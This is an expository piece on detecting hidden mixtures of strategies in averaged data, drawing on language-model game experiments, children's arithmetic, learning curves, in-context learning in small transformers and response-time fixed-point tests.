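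Foster used a version of matching pennies. One player, called Row, picks Top or Bottom while the other, called Column, picks Left or Right. Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to avoid a match. An opponent can exploit predictable choices, so both players should choose at random with certain probabilities. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. It mixes actions, unlike the mixtures discussed so far, which combine different procedures.

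The Row player should choose Top half the time, because the Column player then gains nothing by favouring Left or Right. Raising Row's prize for the Top-Left outcome doesn't change this, since Column's prizes stay the same. But when Foster raised that prize to eight times the basic amount, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of their replies after reasoning. In an earlier experiment, people chose Top at a similar rate (96%).

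The models could have failed to choose a mixed strategy, or chosen one and failed to carry it out. Foster therefore gave them a second task with no opponent, in which the prompt stated the probability of picking each letter, such as one third and two thirds. When the probabilities were unequal, four of the models always picked the more likely letter after reasoning, and the other two nearly always did. With access to a random-number tool, all six came close to the stated probabilities, and the average gap fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less.

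The tool helped less in the game, because some models often didn't use it. Gemma 4, a model from Google, requested a random number in 98% of decisions when Row's two options were equally attractive, but in only 7% when Row's prize was larger. Gemma 4 could therefore use the tool to carry out a mixed strategy, but usually didn't when the prize was larger. Foster read 16 of its replies from games with the larger prizes and no tool. In all of them, Gemma 4 worked out the correct probabilities and then gave reasons for picking one action anyway.

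Choice frequencies alone could have suggested the opposite. Without the tool, when Row's two options were equally attractive, Gemma 4 chose Top exactly half the time, as someone with a perfect mixed strategy might. It did so because it picked whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had put each action first equally often. If the only candidate strategies had been "always Top", "always Bottom" and "half and half at random", the random one would have fitted Gemma 4's choices very well.

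Foster also let the models see their previous choices while they tried to pick two letters equally often. Gemma 4 picked each letter exactly five times in all 48 sequences of ten choices, whereas random choices would split evenly in only about 12 of the 48. Although its overall frequencies were right, Gemma 4 seems to have been aiming for five of each letter in every sequence rather than choosing at random.

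### What "reasoning or memorising" leaves out

When people ask whether a language model was reasoning or memorising, they are also choosing from a list of candidate strategies, one with only two entries. Neither fits well when a model picks the first option, fills a quota, or works out an answer but doesn't act on it.

A modified bat-and-ball puzzle shows what a longer list could reveal. Suppose the bat and ball cost $1.30 together, and the bat costs 50 cents more than the ball.

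| Procedure | Price of the ball |
|---|---|
| Algebra | 40 cents |
| Recalling the answer to the famous puzzle | 5 cents |
| Subtracting 50 cents from the total | 80 cents |
| Repeating the famous solution, including its $1 difference | 15 cents |

This one problem separates four procedures. It also makes errors easier to recognise than a two-option question would, because a random slip in the algebra is unlikely to give exactly 5 or 15 cents. Someone considering only two candidate procedures would have trouble explaining an answer of 15 cents, which comes from applying a remembered method to a new total.

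The correct answer still doesn't show which strategy the model used. A model could have memorised the rule "subtract the difference from the total, then halve the result", which gives 40 cents here and the right answer for any other prices. Changing the numbers would not distinguish this rule from algebra, but changing the structure might. If the total stays the same but the bat costs four times as much as the ball, the problem gives no difference to subtract, and the ball costs 26 cents. A model that gets this right must have another procedure, which could be another memorised rule. We therefore can't test whether a model is "memorising" until we specify whether we mean an answer, a worked solution or a general rule.

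## Checking whether an average hides several strategies

A strategy can closely fit the average of a person's responses even if the person rarely used it. The psychologist Robert Siegler showed this with children's addition in his 1987 paper *The perils of averaging data over strategies*.

### One counting strategy that turned out to be five approaches

Psychologists had long used the time children take to add numbers to infer how they do it. *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts* describes a hypothetical mental counter that a child can set to any number and then raise one step at a time. In the most efficient of the five ways to add two numbers with this counter, the child starts from the larger number and counts on, so 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". The time should then rise linearly with the smaller number, because the child counts up that many steps.

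It did, both for groups and for individual children, in Europe and in North America. According to *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988), most researchers accepted by the 1980s that first and second graders consistently add this way.

In the 1987 study, Siegler timed young children on simple addition problems and asked them how they had solved each one. When he averaged the times over all trials, he got the familiar straight line. But the children reported five approaches, and most reported using at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

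Siegler then sorted the times by reported strategy. On the trials where children said they had counted on from the larger number, the smaller number explained 86% of the variance in times, more than in any earlier study. On trials with any of the other approaches, it never explained as much as 40%. If the children had been making up their reports, sorting by them should not have separated the times so well. (How far to trust such reports in general is a question for a later section.)

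The average can follow the straight line because children choose different strategies for different problems. In this invented example, every sum is 10. Children either recall the answer, which takes 2 seconds, or count from one, which takes 8.

| Problem | Trials on which children count from one | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 10% | 2.6 s |
| 8 + 2 | 20% | 3.2 s |
| 7 + 3 | 30% | 3.8 s |
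| 6 + 4 | 40% | 4.4 s |

The average rises by exactly 0.6 seconds for each unit of the smaller number. An investigator would conclude that children count on from the larger number at 0.6 seconds per count, although no child in the example does so. Siegler reports that real children count from one more often on 5 + 5 than on 9 + 1, so part of the slope in his averages probably came from this kind of change in strategy.

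Averages over strategies don't always look so tidy. According to the power law of practice, the time for the *N*th attempt at a task is

T = B × N^(−α)

where *B* is the time for the first attempt and α is the rate of improvement. If α is .5, four times as much practice halves the time. Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, had people practise made-up arithmetic until they had stopped calculating and simply remembered the answers, which happened by about the 60th exposure to each problem. The law failed for the times as a whole but held within each strategy. Delaney, Reder and colleagues, in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, also conclude that the law applies separately to each strategy. Here the average fitted badly and so gave the mixture away, whereas in Siegler's study it fitted well and hid it.

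### Sudden learning that averages into a smooth curve

Averaging over people causes a similar problem. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each completed 100 blocks of six trials. Every learner guessed at first, then leapt to nearly perfect accuracy between one block and the next, as if they had discovered a rule. The leap came at block 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks.

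The group average rose smoothly. Around block 18, about 16% of such learners would have made the leap, so the average would be about 58%. It would be about 75% at block 50 and 92% at block 82, even though a typical learner never has an accuracy of 75%.

Smith and Ell address this by lining up people's results at the block where each person reached a criterion, then averaging across people for each block before and after it. The criterion was at least five right out of six in a long run of blocks. Among people who had learned to sort striped patterns by a rule, accuracy averaged 56% before the criterion and 97% after it, and 40 percentage points of the rise came between two successive blocks. In a second experiment, with rectangles, the averages were 55% and 96%.

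However, lining people up can also make a leap appear where none happened. A steady learner who is right 90% of the time gets five or six right in about 89% of blocks. The block just before the criterion run must be one of the other blocks, where this learner averages only 64%. Smith and Ell found this illusion with ALCOVE, a model that learns gradually by comparing new cases with remembered ones. Its curve seemed to jump at the criterion, but when they froze the model just before that point and tested it further, its true accuracy was already above 90%.

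They therefore simulated 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the criterion. An observed accuracy of 55% before the criterion came from a true accuracy of about 56%, and the observed 96% after it was also accurate. The illusion is small for people because someone near chance rarely gets five out of six right by luck. People's jumps in accuracy were real, at least in these tasks, which had a simple rule to find.

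Science News' *Learning curve not so smooth* describes a study that repeatedly tested whether children understood that other people can hold false beliefs. Of 43 children who failed at least one of the first three trials, five went abruptly from failing to passing, but another 22 improved in other ways, for example from a 12% chance of passing to a 50% chance. None moved steadily from failing to passing, although a smooth group curve would suggest that they did.

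Even when every individual improves smoothly, the average curve can have a different shape from the individual curves. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites simulations in which averaging individual exponential curves tended to produce something like a power law. Suppose half of a group eliminate 50% of their remaining errors in each session and the other half eliminate 10%. The group's errors fall by 30% in the first session but by about 10% in the eleventh, because the fast learners have few errors left. The group's learning seems to slow down, although each person still eliminates the same percentage of their remaining errors in every session.

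Psychologists have long known about these problems. *Slow or sudden*, a review written for neuroscientists, quotes a warning from the 1930s that behaviour has to be studied in "the actual individual as an individual". But individual data are noisy, and the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* cautions that a smooth curve often explains apparent steps just as well. Identifying a real step takes a very large number of observations.

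### When a mixture and a blend give different answers

Suppose one strategy gives the answer A with probability .9 and another gives it with probability .5. Someone who uses each strategy half the time gives A with probability .7, and so does someone who averages the two probabilities on every problem. In both cases, the expected share of A answers is 70%, however many single responses the investigator collects.

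Responses that belong together can separate the two, provided that the person keeps to one strategy for a while. If someone picks a strategy at the start of a run of problems and holds it throughout, the chance that two responses from the same run are both A is

(.9² + .5²) / 2 = .53

For the blend, the probability that both responses are A is .7² = .49. The mixture's figure is higher because one A response makes it more likely that the person is using the strategy that favours A, and so that the next response will also be A.

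| Chance that every response in a run is A | One response | Two responses | Ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy held for the whole run | .70 | .53 | .17 |
| Strategy redrawn for each response | .70 | .49 | .03 |
| Blend on every response | .70 | .49 | .03 |

The gap between .53 and .49 is so small that an investigator would need roughly 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Runs of ten are much more informative, because someone who sticks with a strategy will produce ten As in a row about six times as often as someone who blends.

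If the person redraws the strategy for every response, an investigator can't tell the accounts apart from the answers alone. The two lower rows of the table are identical for runs of any length, so the investigator would need other evidence, such as the distribution of response times.

Even a clear link between responses in the same run doesn't prove that the person had two strategies. Someone who always blends, but whose blend changes with tiredness or mood, might give A with probability .9 in some runs and .5 in others. The link shows that something persisted through the run, but not whether it was the choice of strategy or the proportions of the blend.

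Some blends are easier to detect because they combine the strategies before turning them into probabilities. A person might average the log-odds, the measure of evidence that the accumulation models use. If the two strategies produce A with probabilities .9 and .5, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of .75, compared with .70 for an equal mixture. An investigator who didn't know the weights could make the blend match the mixture by lowering the first strategy's weight in the blend from .5 to .39. But on a second problem, where the strategies give .99 and .5, the reweighted blend would produce A with probability .86 and the mixture with probability .745.

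You can't always tell which kind of model it is from its name. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues fitted what they call a mixture-of-strategies model to mice finding their way through mazes (*Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, 2026). The mazes were grids of 36 towers joined by walkways, and on each trial a light marked a random tower where the mouse could get water. A mouse could head straight towards the light or use its knowledge of the walkways, which sometimes meant moving away from the light first.

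At each step, the model scores every direction by how much it reduces the straight-line distance to the goal, how much it reduces the distance along the shortest path, and whether it avoids turning back. It then converts the weighted sum of these scores into the probability that the mouse will choose that direction. Both kinds of navigation contribute to every choice, so the model is a blend.

Pereira and colleagues found that the layout of the walkways strongly influenced the mice's choices, and the direction of the goal had a weaker influence. This doesn't show whether the mice combined the two at every junction. The model would also give weight to both if a mouse usually followed the walkways and occasionally just headed for the light.

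### Memorising and generalising in small networks

The same question arises for neural networks that learn in context, adapting their predictions to the examples in a prompt without changing their weights. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by a limited set of tasks. They varied the number of tasks from 4 to 4,096 and tracked each network throughout training.

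They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes the current sequence comes from one of the tasks in the training set. It averages the predictions for those tasks, weighting each by how likely that task is given the sequence so far. The generalising predictor assumes the sequence could come from any task in the wider range from which the training tasks were drawn.

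In one of the three kinds of problem, the network takes a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Suppose the training set contained only two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 50%, and a new sequence has one red ball in ten draws. The memorising predictor assigns nearly all its probability to the 50% urn, so it gives red a probability of .50. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour and takes the proportion, giving 2/12, or about .17. The generalising predictor is probably much closer if the urn is new, but the memorising predictor is right if this is the 50% urn and the draws were unusual.

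The second kind of problem is linear regression, in which each output is a weighted sum of some inputs plus noise. The memorising predictor averages over the sets of weights used in training, while the generalising predictor estimates the weights from the examples in the sequence. The third is classification, in which the network is given labelled items and has to label another. The memorising predictor matches the new item to items from training and ignores the rest of the sequence, while the generalising predictor uses the labels of similar items in the sequence.

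Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised at first and memorised later.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured this with a relative distance. If *d* is the distance between two sets of predictions, *h* the network, *M* the memorising predictor and *G* the generalising one, then

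relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M)]

Scores run from 0 for a network identical to *G* to 1 for a network identical to *M*. If the predictors are 10 units apart and the network is 7 from *G* and 3 from *M*, the network scores .7.

The measure assumes that the network lies on a line between the two predictors. A network 9 units from both resembles neither, but it would score .5, the same as a network halfway between them. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also report the absolute distances, and they apply their theory only after an initial period of training, once some combination of the two predictors describes the network well. They also cut off the occasional score below 0 or above 1.

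### The trade-off between loss and complexity

In their theory, the network's prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = p × M + (1 − p) × G

The weight *p* depends on each predictor's loss and complexity. Loss measures how badly a predictor does on the training data. The memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss, because it stores the exact tasks. Complexity matters because memorising requires a long list of tasks, and neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code for each predictor, together with any data it needs, and taking the smallest file size.

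After *N* steps of training, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where *L* is loss and *K* is complexity, and *p* is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). The loss term grows with training, while the complexity term stays the same. The three constants α, β and γ are estimated from the networks' behaviour. Because α is between 0 and 1, each further step of training adds less evidence than the one before.

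Suppose the loss term is 0.02 × √N and the complexity term is 6. After 10,000 steps, η is 2 − 6 = −4, and memorising has a weight of 2%. The weight reaches 50% after 90,000 steps, when the two terms are equal, and 98% after 250,000 steps. If a larger set of tasks doubled the complexity term to 12, the network would reach 50% only after 360,000 steps, four times as long. The theory therefore predicts that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and the networks mostly behaved this way.

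Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 setups, which differed in features such as sequence length and network width. On average, R² (the share of variance explained) was .97 for linear regression, the rank correlation was .97 for the urns, and agreement was .92 for classification. The theory's weights also correlated at .98 or more with the relative distances, to which they had not been fitted.

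These results are very good for three constants, with some exceptions. In three classification setups, the compressed file sizes did not reflect how easily the network memorised a few items, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of the generalising predictor by five. Networks trained at a constant learning rate also tended to stop before they had memorised fully, contrary to the theory.

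### What the close fit shows about switching

The transitions in this work happen during training, and the weight *p* depends on how long and on how many tasks a network has trained, not on the prompt. So the theory explains why one network memorises and another generalises, but it doesn't include a step where a trained network chooses a strategy for the problem at hand, as people do in rational metareasoning.

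A network could still be switching between *M* and *G* from one sequence to the next, and the average relative distance wouldn't show it. Suppose the two predictors are 10 units apart. A network that always blends them equally is 5 units from each. A network that copies *M* on half the sequences and *G* on the other half is either 0 or 10 units from each, which also averages 5. Both networks have an average relative distance of .5.

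The fit to individual predictions is better evidence, because a switching network would miss the weighted average whenever the two predictors disagree. But a high R² doesn't rule out switching. If the correct outputs have a standard deviation of 3 and the predictors typically differ by 1, a network that switches at random misses the equal blend by 0.5 each time, and R² is still about .97 (1 − 0.25/9). One predictor also dominates under most of the conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues tested, and there blending and switching produce practically the same outputs. The two strategies are easiest to tell apart in networks near the crossover, on sequences where the predictors disagree strongly. A blending network's output should fall between the predictors on every one of these sequences, while a switching network's output should be close to one or the other.

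Even if the network's predictions fall in between every time, it needn't contain two procedures whose results it averages, since a single calculation could also give intermediate predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues say they don't explain how a network weights the two solutions when it makes a prediction. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

### Averages over prompts, samples and training runs

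With a language model, an investigator can average over different prompts, repeated samples for the same prompt, or networks from separate training runs, and each average can hide a different kind of variation.

A model that solves 70% of a set of altered bat-and-ball puzzles might have a 70% chance on every puzzle, or it might always solve seven in ten and never solve the rest. Sampling two answers to each puzzle can distinguish these cases, because both answers will be right on about 49% of the puzzles in the first case and 70% in the second. But the second result would only show that some puzzles are harder for the model than others, which could be true even if it used the same procedure on all of them.

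An average over repeated replies to one prompt can also hide a mixture of strategies. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random. It might give equal probability to an opening that sets up an equation and to one that states the famous answer of 5 cents. Because the model continues from the text it has already written, the draw may commit it to one method for the rest of the reply. A blend of strategies inside the network can therefore become a mixture across its replies. If a reply contains several puzzles, the investigator can treat it as a run and check whether right answers cluster within replies more than they would by chance. The investigator can also sort replies by the method they appear to use, as Siegler sorted children's times, but this relies on the written steps being faithful.

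Averaging over training runs raises the same problem that Smith and Ell found with people. Suppose ten networks each switch rapidly from generalising to memorising, but at different points between 50,000 and 150,000 steps. Their average relative distance would rise slowly over that range and pass .5 near the middle, when about five had switched and five had not.

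## Using response times to test for a mixture of two strategies

Someone who picks a strategy afresh for every problem can give the same answers, in the same proportions, as someone who always blends two strategies. Their response times may still differ. If one strategy is quick and the other slow, the first person produces a set of quick responses and a set of slow ones, while the second has no reason to. Mixture models of response times build on this. They treat the times in each experimental condition as draws from two distributions, one for each strategy. (For a language model, the length of the chain of thought might play the part of the response time, which the next section takes up.)

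### The fast-guess model

People who answer faster usually make more errors. *Fast guesses in choice reaction time* (Ollman, 1966) explained this as a mixture of two strategies. On some trials people guess without waiting to identify what they see, and on the others they identify it before responding. As *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the model, each kind of response takes a constant time, and people in a hurry guess more often.

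Suppose guesses take 250 milliseconds (ms) and are right half the time, while proper responses take 450 ms and are always right. Someone who guesses on 20% of trials averages 410 ms and gets 90% right. Someone who guesses on 60% averages 330 ms and gets 70% right. These two people differ in average speed and accuracy only because they guess at different rates.

We can use the errors to correct for the guesses. If this person guesses on 40 trials out of 100, about 20 guesses are wrong and 20 are right. The 80 right answers average 400 ms. If we remove 20 of them at 250 ms, the average time of the errors, the remaining 60 average 450 ms, which is the time for a proper response. Yellott's *Correction for guessing in choice reaction time* gave a formula that recovers the whole distribution of proper responses, whatever the share of guesses. He then applied the idea to three experiments in *Correction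 for fast guessing and the speed-accuracy tradeoff in choice reaction time* (1971). The estimated average time for proper responses stayed almost constant while accuracy ranged from chance to nearly perfect.

Yellott's participants only had to tell colours apart, and Heitz suspects that the task was so easy that people could meet the deadlines only by guessing. A year later, Richard Swensson used a harder task with rectangles and separated out the trials that were likely guesses. In the remaining trials, accuracy still depended on how long people took, which contradicts the model. The model also implies that errors are faster than correct answers on average, but in many experiments they are slower. Heitz concludes that mixtures can't be the only explanation of the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

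### The time that all mixtures share

The fast-guess model makes specific assumptions about guessing. In 1968, Jean-Claude Falmagne proved a theorem about mixtures of any two distributions. Let *f₁* and *f₂* be the probability densities of the response times under two strategies. A density gives how common responses are around a particular time. If a person uses the first strategy on a share *p* of trials, the density of all their response times is

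g(t) = p × f₁(t) + (1 − p) × f₂(t)

Now take a time *t₀* at which the two densities are equal, so that *f₁*(*t₀*) = *f₂*(*t₀*) = *c*. Then

g(t₀) = p × c + (1 − p) × c = c

The share *p* has dropped out, so responses at *t₀* are equally common no matter how often the person uses each strategy. The curves for all the mixtures therefore cross at *t₀*, and this crossing is called the fixed point.

For example, suppose the slow strategy's response times are normally distributed with a mean of 700 ms and a standard deviation of 200 ms, and the fast strategy's with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms. The two densities are equal near 624 ms. An equal mixture of the two has a mean of 600 ms. A single process could also produce a mean of 600 ms, perhaps with a standard deviation of 150 ms, if the person worked at an intermediate pace. The table shows how many of 1,000 responses would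 fall in a 10 ms window around each of three times.

| | 590 ms | 624 ms | 714 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow strategy only | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Fast strategy only | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Half of each | 22 | 19 | 12 |
| Single process at an intermediate pace | 27 | 26 | 20 |

The mixture's curve meets both strategies' curves at 624 ms. The single process's curve meets the fast strategy's curve near 590 ms and the slow strategy's near 714 ms, so there is no point where all three meet. A researcher could not have distinguished the two accounts from the averages alone.

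These particular curves cross a second time, near 243 ms, because the slow strategy's times are more spread out and include more of the very shortest times. Every mixture's curve also passes through this point, but so few responses are this fast that the crossing would be hard to find in data.

A response time includes the time it takes to press a key, which has nothing to do with the strategy. Ashby (2024), in *On Using the Fixed-Point Property of Binary Mixtures to Discriminate Among Models*, proves that the test still works if key-press times have the same distribution under every condition and don't depend on decision time. Adding key-press time to a mixture gives the same result as adding it to each strategy's decision times and then mixing, so the fixed point moves but doesn't disappear.

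### The test in four steps

Any two overlapping curves like these cross somewhere, so an investigator needs at least three conditions in which people use the strategies in different proportions. Van Maanen, de Jong and van Rijn (2014) turned the theorem into a statistical test in *How to Assess the Existence of Competing Strategies in Cognitive Tasks*. The current version, which includes a check added later, has four steps.

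1. Check that response times differ between the conditions.
2. Estimate a smooth curve for each person in each condition, by placing a small bell curve over every response time and adding them up.
3. Find where each pair of curves crosses. Three conditions make three pairs, so each person contributes three crossing points.
4. Test whether the three crossing points are the same across people.

An ordinary significance test can show that crossing points differ, but it can't show that they are the same, because a failure to find a difference may only mean that there were too few data. For the last step, Van Maanen and colleagues therefore use a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if the crossing points all have the same average location with how probable they are if the locations differ. A Bayes factor of 10 for a fixed point means that the data are ten times as probable if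 the location is the same as if it differs.

In a simulation of 50 people who mixed two strategies, with 200 responses each per condition, the Bayes factor was about 10 in favor of a fixed point. In another simulation, the test began to distinguish mixtures from single processes that shifted between conditions once the two extremes were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. A mixture of two strategies that close together looks like one ordinary distribution, so the test can in principle detect mixtures that nobody would see in a plot.

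### When the test breaks down

*Three Boundary Conditions for Computing the Fixed-Point Property in Binary Mixture Data* (Van Maanen, Couto and Lebreton, 2016) describes three situations in which the result is hard to interpret.

The first is an experiment in which the conditions have no effect on response times. The curves then lie on top of each other, so the test finds no difference between their crossing points and favours a fixed point, but this is not evidence of a mixture. The check in step 1 is meant to prevent this.

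In the second, the strategies are so different that the times form two clear humps. Few responses fall between the humps, so chance bumps in the estimated curves can move the crossing points. In an example with means of 400 and 1,000 ms, a narrow smoothing curve of 20 ms showed both humps but not the fixed point. A very wide one of 500 ms showed the fixed point but hid the humps. Using the wide curve is legitimate because smoothing a mixture gives the same result as mixing the two smoothed distributions, but an investigator who uses it can't claim that the data had only one hump.

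In the third and most troublesome situation, people do use two strategies but there is no fixed point. The theorem guarantees a fixed point only if the proportions of the strategies change between conditions while each strategy's distribution of times stays the same. Suppose that in the condition with an equal mixture, people also respond 100 ms faster, whichever strategy they use. In the example above, the mixture would then cross the slow curve near 558 ms and the fast curve near 408 ms and again near 666 ms, so the three curves would no longer cross at a single point.

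The same thing happens if the choice of strategy depends on the problem. If someone guesses whenever a careful answer would take too long, the slowest careful answers disappear and the remaining ones are faster on average. When van Maanen and colleagues simulated a link of this kind, the test supported a fixed point only if the link was close to zero. Rational metareasoning implies such a link, so the kind of mixture it predicts could easily fail the test.

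Ashby considers finding a fixed point much more informative than not finding one, because a mixture can fail to produce one for several reasons, but a single process should produce one only by coincidence. If some settings of a single-process model happened to make all the curves cross at one time, almost any small change in those settings would stop them from doing so.

### Where researchers have found a fixed point

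Most of the positive results come from studies of task switching. People who alternate between two simple tasks are slower just after a switch, even when they know it is coming and have time to prepare. Ritske de Jong proposed that people prepare fully on some trials and not at all on others. Van Maanen and colleagues tested this in 2014 on data from 20 people, comparing trials that repeated a task after a long pause, switched tasks after a long pause, or switched tasks after a short pause. The data were 3.4 times as probable with a common crossing point as without one.

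Grange (2016), in *Temporal Distinctiveness in Task Switching*, looked at trials on which the task stayed the same. According to the theory he tested, people are fast if they can retrieve their memory of the last trial and slow if they can't. Retrieval is supposed to be easier when the last trial stands out in time, with a long gap before it and a short gap after it. He compared three ratios between these gaps. The average curves crossed just after one second, and the Bayes factor for a fixed point was again about 3.4.

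The evidence from economic choice is mixed. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* (Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton, 2020) reports an experiment in which people chose between a safer and a riskier lottery, under varying time pressure and over a long session. When the researchers compared the beginning, middle and end of the session, the data were 3 times as probable with a fixed point as without one. They suggest that a learned habit of picking the usual kind of lottery gradually took over some of the choices. When they compared levels of time pressure, the data were 8.3 times as probable without a fixed point. Time pressure seems to have changed how people made their decisions, not just how often they used each of two strategies.

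The clearest negative result concerns how people trade accuracy for speed, which the fast-guess model was meant to explain. In *Speed-accuracy trade-off behavior*, Van Maanen simulated two accounts of hurrying. In one, people lower the threshold of evidence they need before responding. In the other, they keep the same threshold but guess more often. Both made the simulated responses faster and less accurate, but only guessing produced a fixed point. He then analysed data from 20 people who had judged the direction of moving dots on 840 trials, with a cue before each trial that stressed speed, accuracy or neither. The data were 53 times as probable without a fixed point as with one.

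This result counts against a pure mixture of guesses and careful decisions. It is what we would expect if people adjusted a threshold, but it doesn't prove that they did. Van Maanen points out that a cue to be fast might also make people more ready to move their fingers on every trial, whatever their strategy, and this alone would remove the fixed point that a mixture would produce.

### How often the test is right

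A Bayes factor describes only the crossing points. To estimate the chance that an investigator reaches the right conclusion about strategies, someone has to apply the test to responses whose strategy is already known. Couto, Lebreton and van Maanen (2023), in *Specificity and sensitivity of the fixed-point test for binary mixture distributions*, did this with 44 people who chose between lotteries under two instructions. In some blocks, people had to calculate each lottery's expected value (its probability times its prize) and pick the lottery with the higher value. In the others, they followed their own preference and responded about 0.7 seconds faster.

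The researchers then built artificial experiments from these real trials, with 40 trials per person in each of three conditions. In some experiments, the share of calculation trials changed across the conditions, for example from 100% to 50% to 0%. In the controls, half the trials in every condition were calculation trials, but each condition drew its trials from a different third of the session. Response times still differed between the control conditions because people got faster during the session. A good test should find a fixed point when the share of calculation trials changes, but not in the controls.

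Couto and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the investigator raises or lowers the Bayes factor required for a detection. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen artificial experiment with a changing mixture has a larger Bayes factor for a fixed point than a randomly chosen control does. A perfect test scores 100% and a coin toss 50%.

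The highest average AUC was 64%, reached without the filter in step 1, which discards experiments whose conditions don't differ enough. With a strict filter, success depended heavily on how much the mixture changed.

| Share of calculation trials in the three conditions | AUC with a strict filter |
|---|---|
| 100%, 50%, 0% | 63.5% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 59.1% |
| 80%, 50%, 20% | 42.9% |
| 70%, 50%, 30% | 7.2% |
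| 60%, 50%, 40% | 0% |

When the mixture changed only a little, the filter threw out nearly all the genuine cases before anyone looked for a fixed point.

Some of these figures are below 50%, but Couto and colleagues put chance at 25% when the filter is on, because an experiment then has to pass two decisions, each with roughly a 50% chance. This baseline is too low when the filter is lenient. With the largest change in the mixture, their most lenient filter discarded nothing, so guessing at the last step would still have scored 50%. The test scored about 63% with that filter, which is 13 percentage points above chance rather than 38.

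The researchers also tried less careful arrangements, such as taking the mostly-calculation trials from the start of the session and the mostly-preference trials from the end, so that the general speeding-up coincided with the change in strategy. Without the filter, the AUC fell to between about 42% and 44%, no better than the 50% expected by chance. With even a lenient filter, it was 1.7% for the largest change in the mixture. Yet the two strategies were still present in the same proportions as before. An investigator who runs all of one condition first and all of another last could therefore miss a real mixture. Spreading the conditions evenly over the session avoids this. More trials per person also help, but going beyond 33 people made little difference.

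These results weaken the argument from coincidence. Ashby's reasoning that a single process almost never produces a shared point applies to exact curves, but investigators have to estimate their curves, often from a few dozen responses, so crossing points that are close together can look like a single point. With an AUC of 64%, a Bayes factor of 3 or 4 is better treated as weak evidence, although Van Maanen and colleagues argued in 2016 that even modest support for a fixed point is strong evidence because fixed points are so unlikely in advance.

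The 2020 lottery result looks especially fragile because it came from comparing the beginning, middle and end of a session. Couto and colleagues later built their controls the same way, and the test often failed to tell those controls from real changes in the mixture.

The controls contained two strategies in every condition, but the correct verdict was still "no fixed point" because the proportions didn't change. A negative result therefore can't show that people used only one strategy. The 64% comes from a single task, and strategies that differ more in speed might be easier to detect.

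### Models that assume a shape

The fixed-point test makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution. Couto and colleagues think this may be why it is not very accurate. An investigator who is willing to specify how long each strategy takes, and how much the times vary, can use the whole distribution instead of the few places where curves cross. Accuracy helps as well, since guesses should be right only half the time. (Some models also use the order of the trials, a matter for the section on sudden switches.)

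*Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model* (Ratcliff and Kang, 2021) reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people judged which way a striped pattern tilted. They were told to respond at speeds ranging from extremely fast to extremely slow. The paper's model assumes that the response times of guesses follow a normal distribution, with an estimated mean of 262 ms, and that all other responses come from evidence accumulation. Unlike the fast-guess model, it lets both the share of guesses and the evidence threshold change with the instructions.

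| Instruction | Share of guesses | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely fast | 73.5% | 0.063 |
| Fast | 20.1% | 0.063 |
| Medium | 0% | 0.072 |
| Slow | 0% | 0.083 |
| Extremely slow | 0% | 0.106 |

(Ratcliff and Kang made the threshold the same for the two fastest conditions, because some people guessed so often that there was little else to estimate it from.)

Both old explanations of hurrying were partly right about these participants, who mostly adjusted their threshold but guessed under extreme pressure. Responses faster than 300 ms were 52% correct, close to chance, which suggests they were guesses. A fixed-point test over all five conditions would probably have failed to detect the mixture, because the careful responses had a different distribution in almost every condition.

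The model reproduced the accuracy and the spread of response times well. Its misfit was 654, above the usual statistical limit of about 500, but Ratcliff and Kang consider this acceptable with almost 5,000 responses per person. Some of the misfit arises because the model assumes a normal distribution centred on 262 ms, which produces too few very fast responses. All but one of the participants had some responses at 31 ms, far too fast to be reactions to the pattern.

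Assuming the wrong shape for response-time distributions can lead an investigator to report two strategies where there was one. Response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and in a model that assumes two symmetrical bell curves, the second curve may describe only that tail. It therefore makes sense to use both the fixed-point test and a model with assumed shapes, as Grange did. After finding a fixed point, he fitted a model with a fast and a slow accumulation process to the same data and found that it described them well. The two analyses use the same responses, so they aren't independent confirmations, but they depend on different assumptions.

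### Why two humps don't settle the matter

Two strategies often produce only one hump in a plot of response times, so the simpler method of looking for two humps can miss a mixture. The equal mixture in the example, with means of 500 and 700 ms, has a single peak near 520 ms and a long slope to the right, much like ordinary response times. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation and contribute equally, a second hump appears only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The share of responses that comes from each strategy also matters. Under extreme time pressure, some of Ratcliff and Kang's participants had response times with two humps, while others guessed so often that their careful responses hardly showed.

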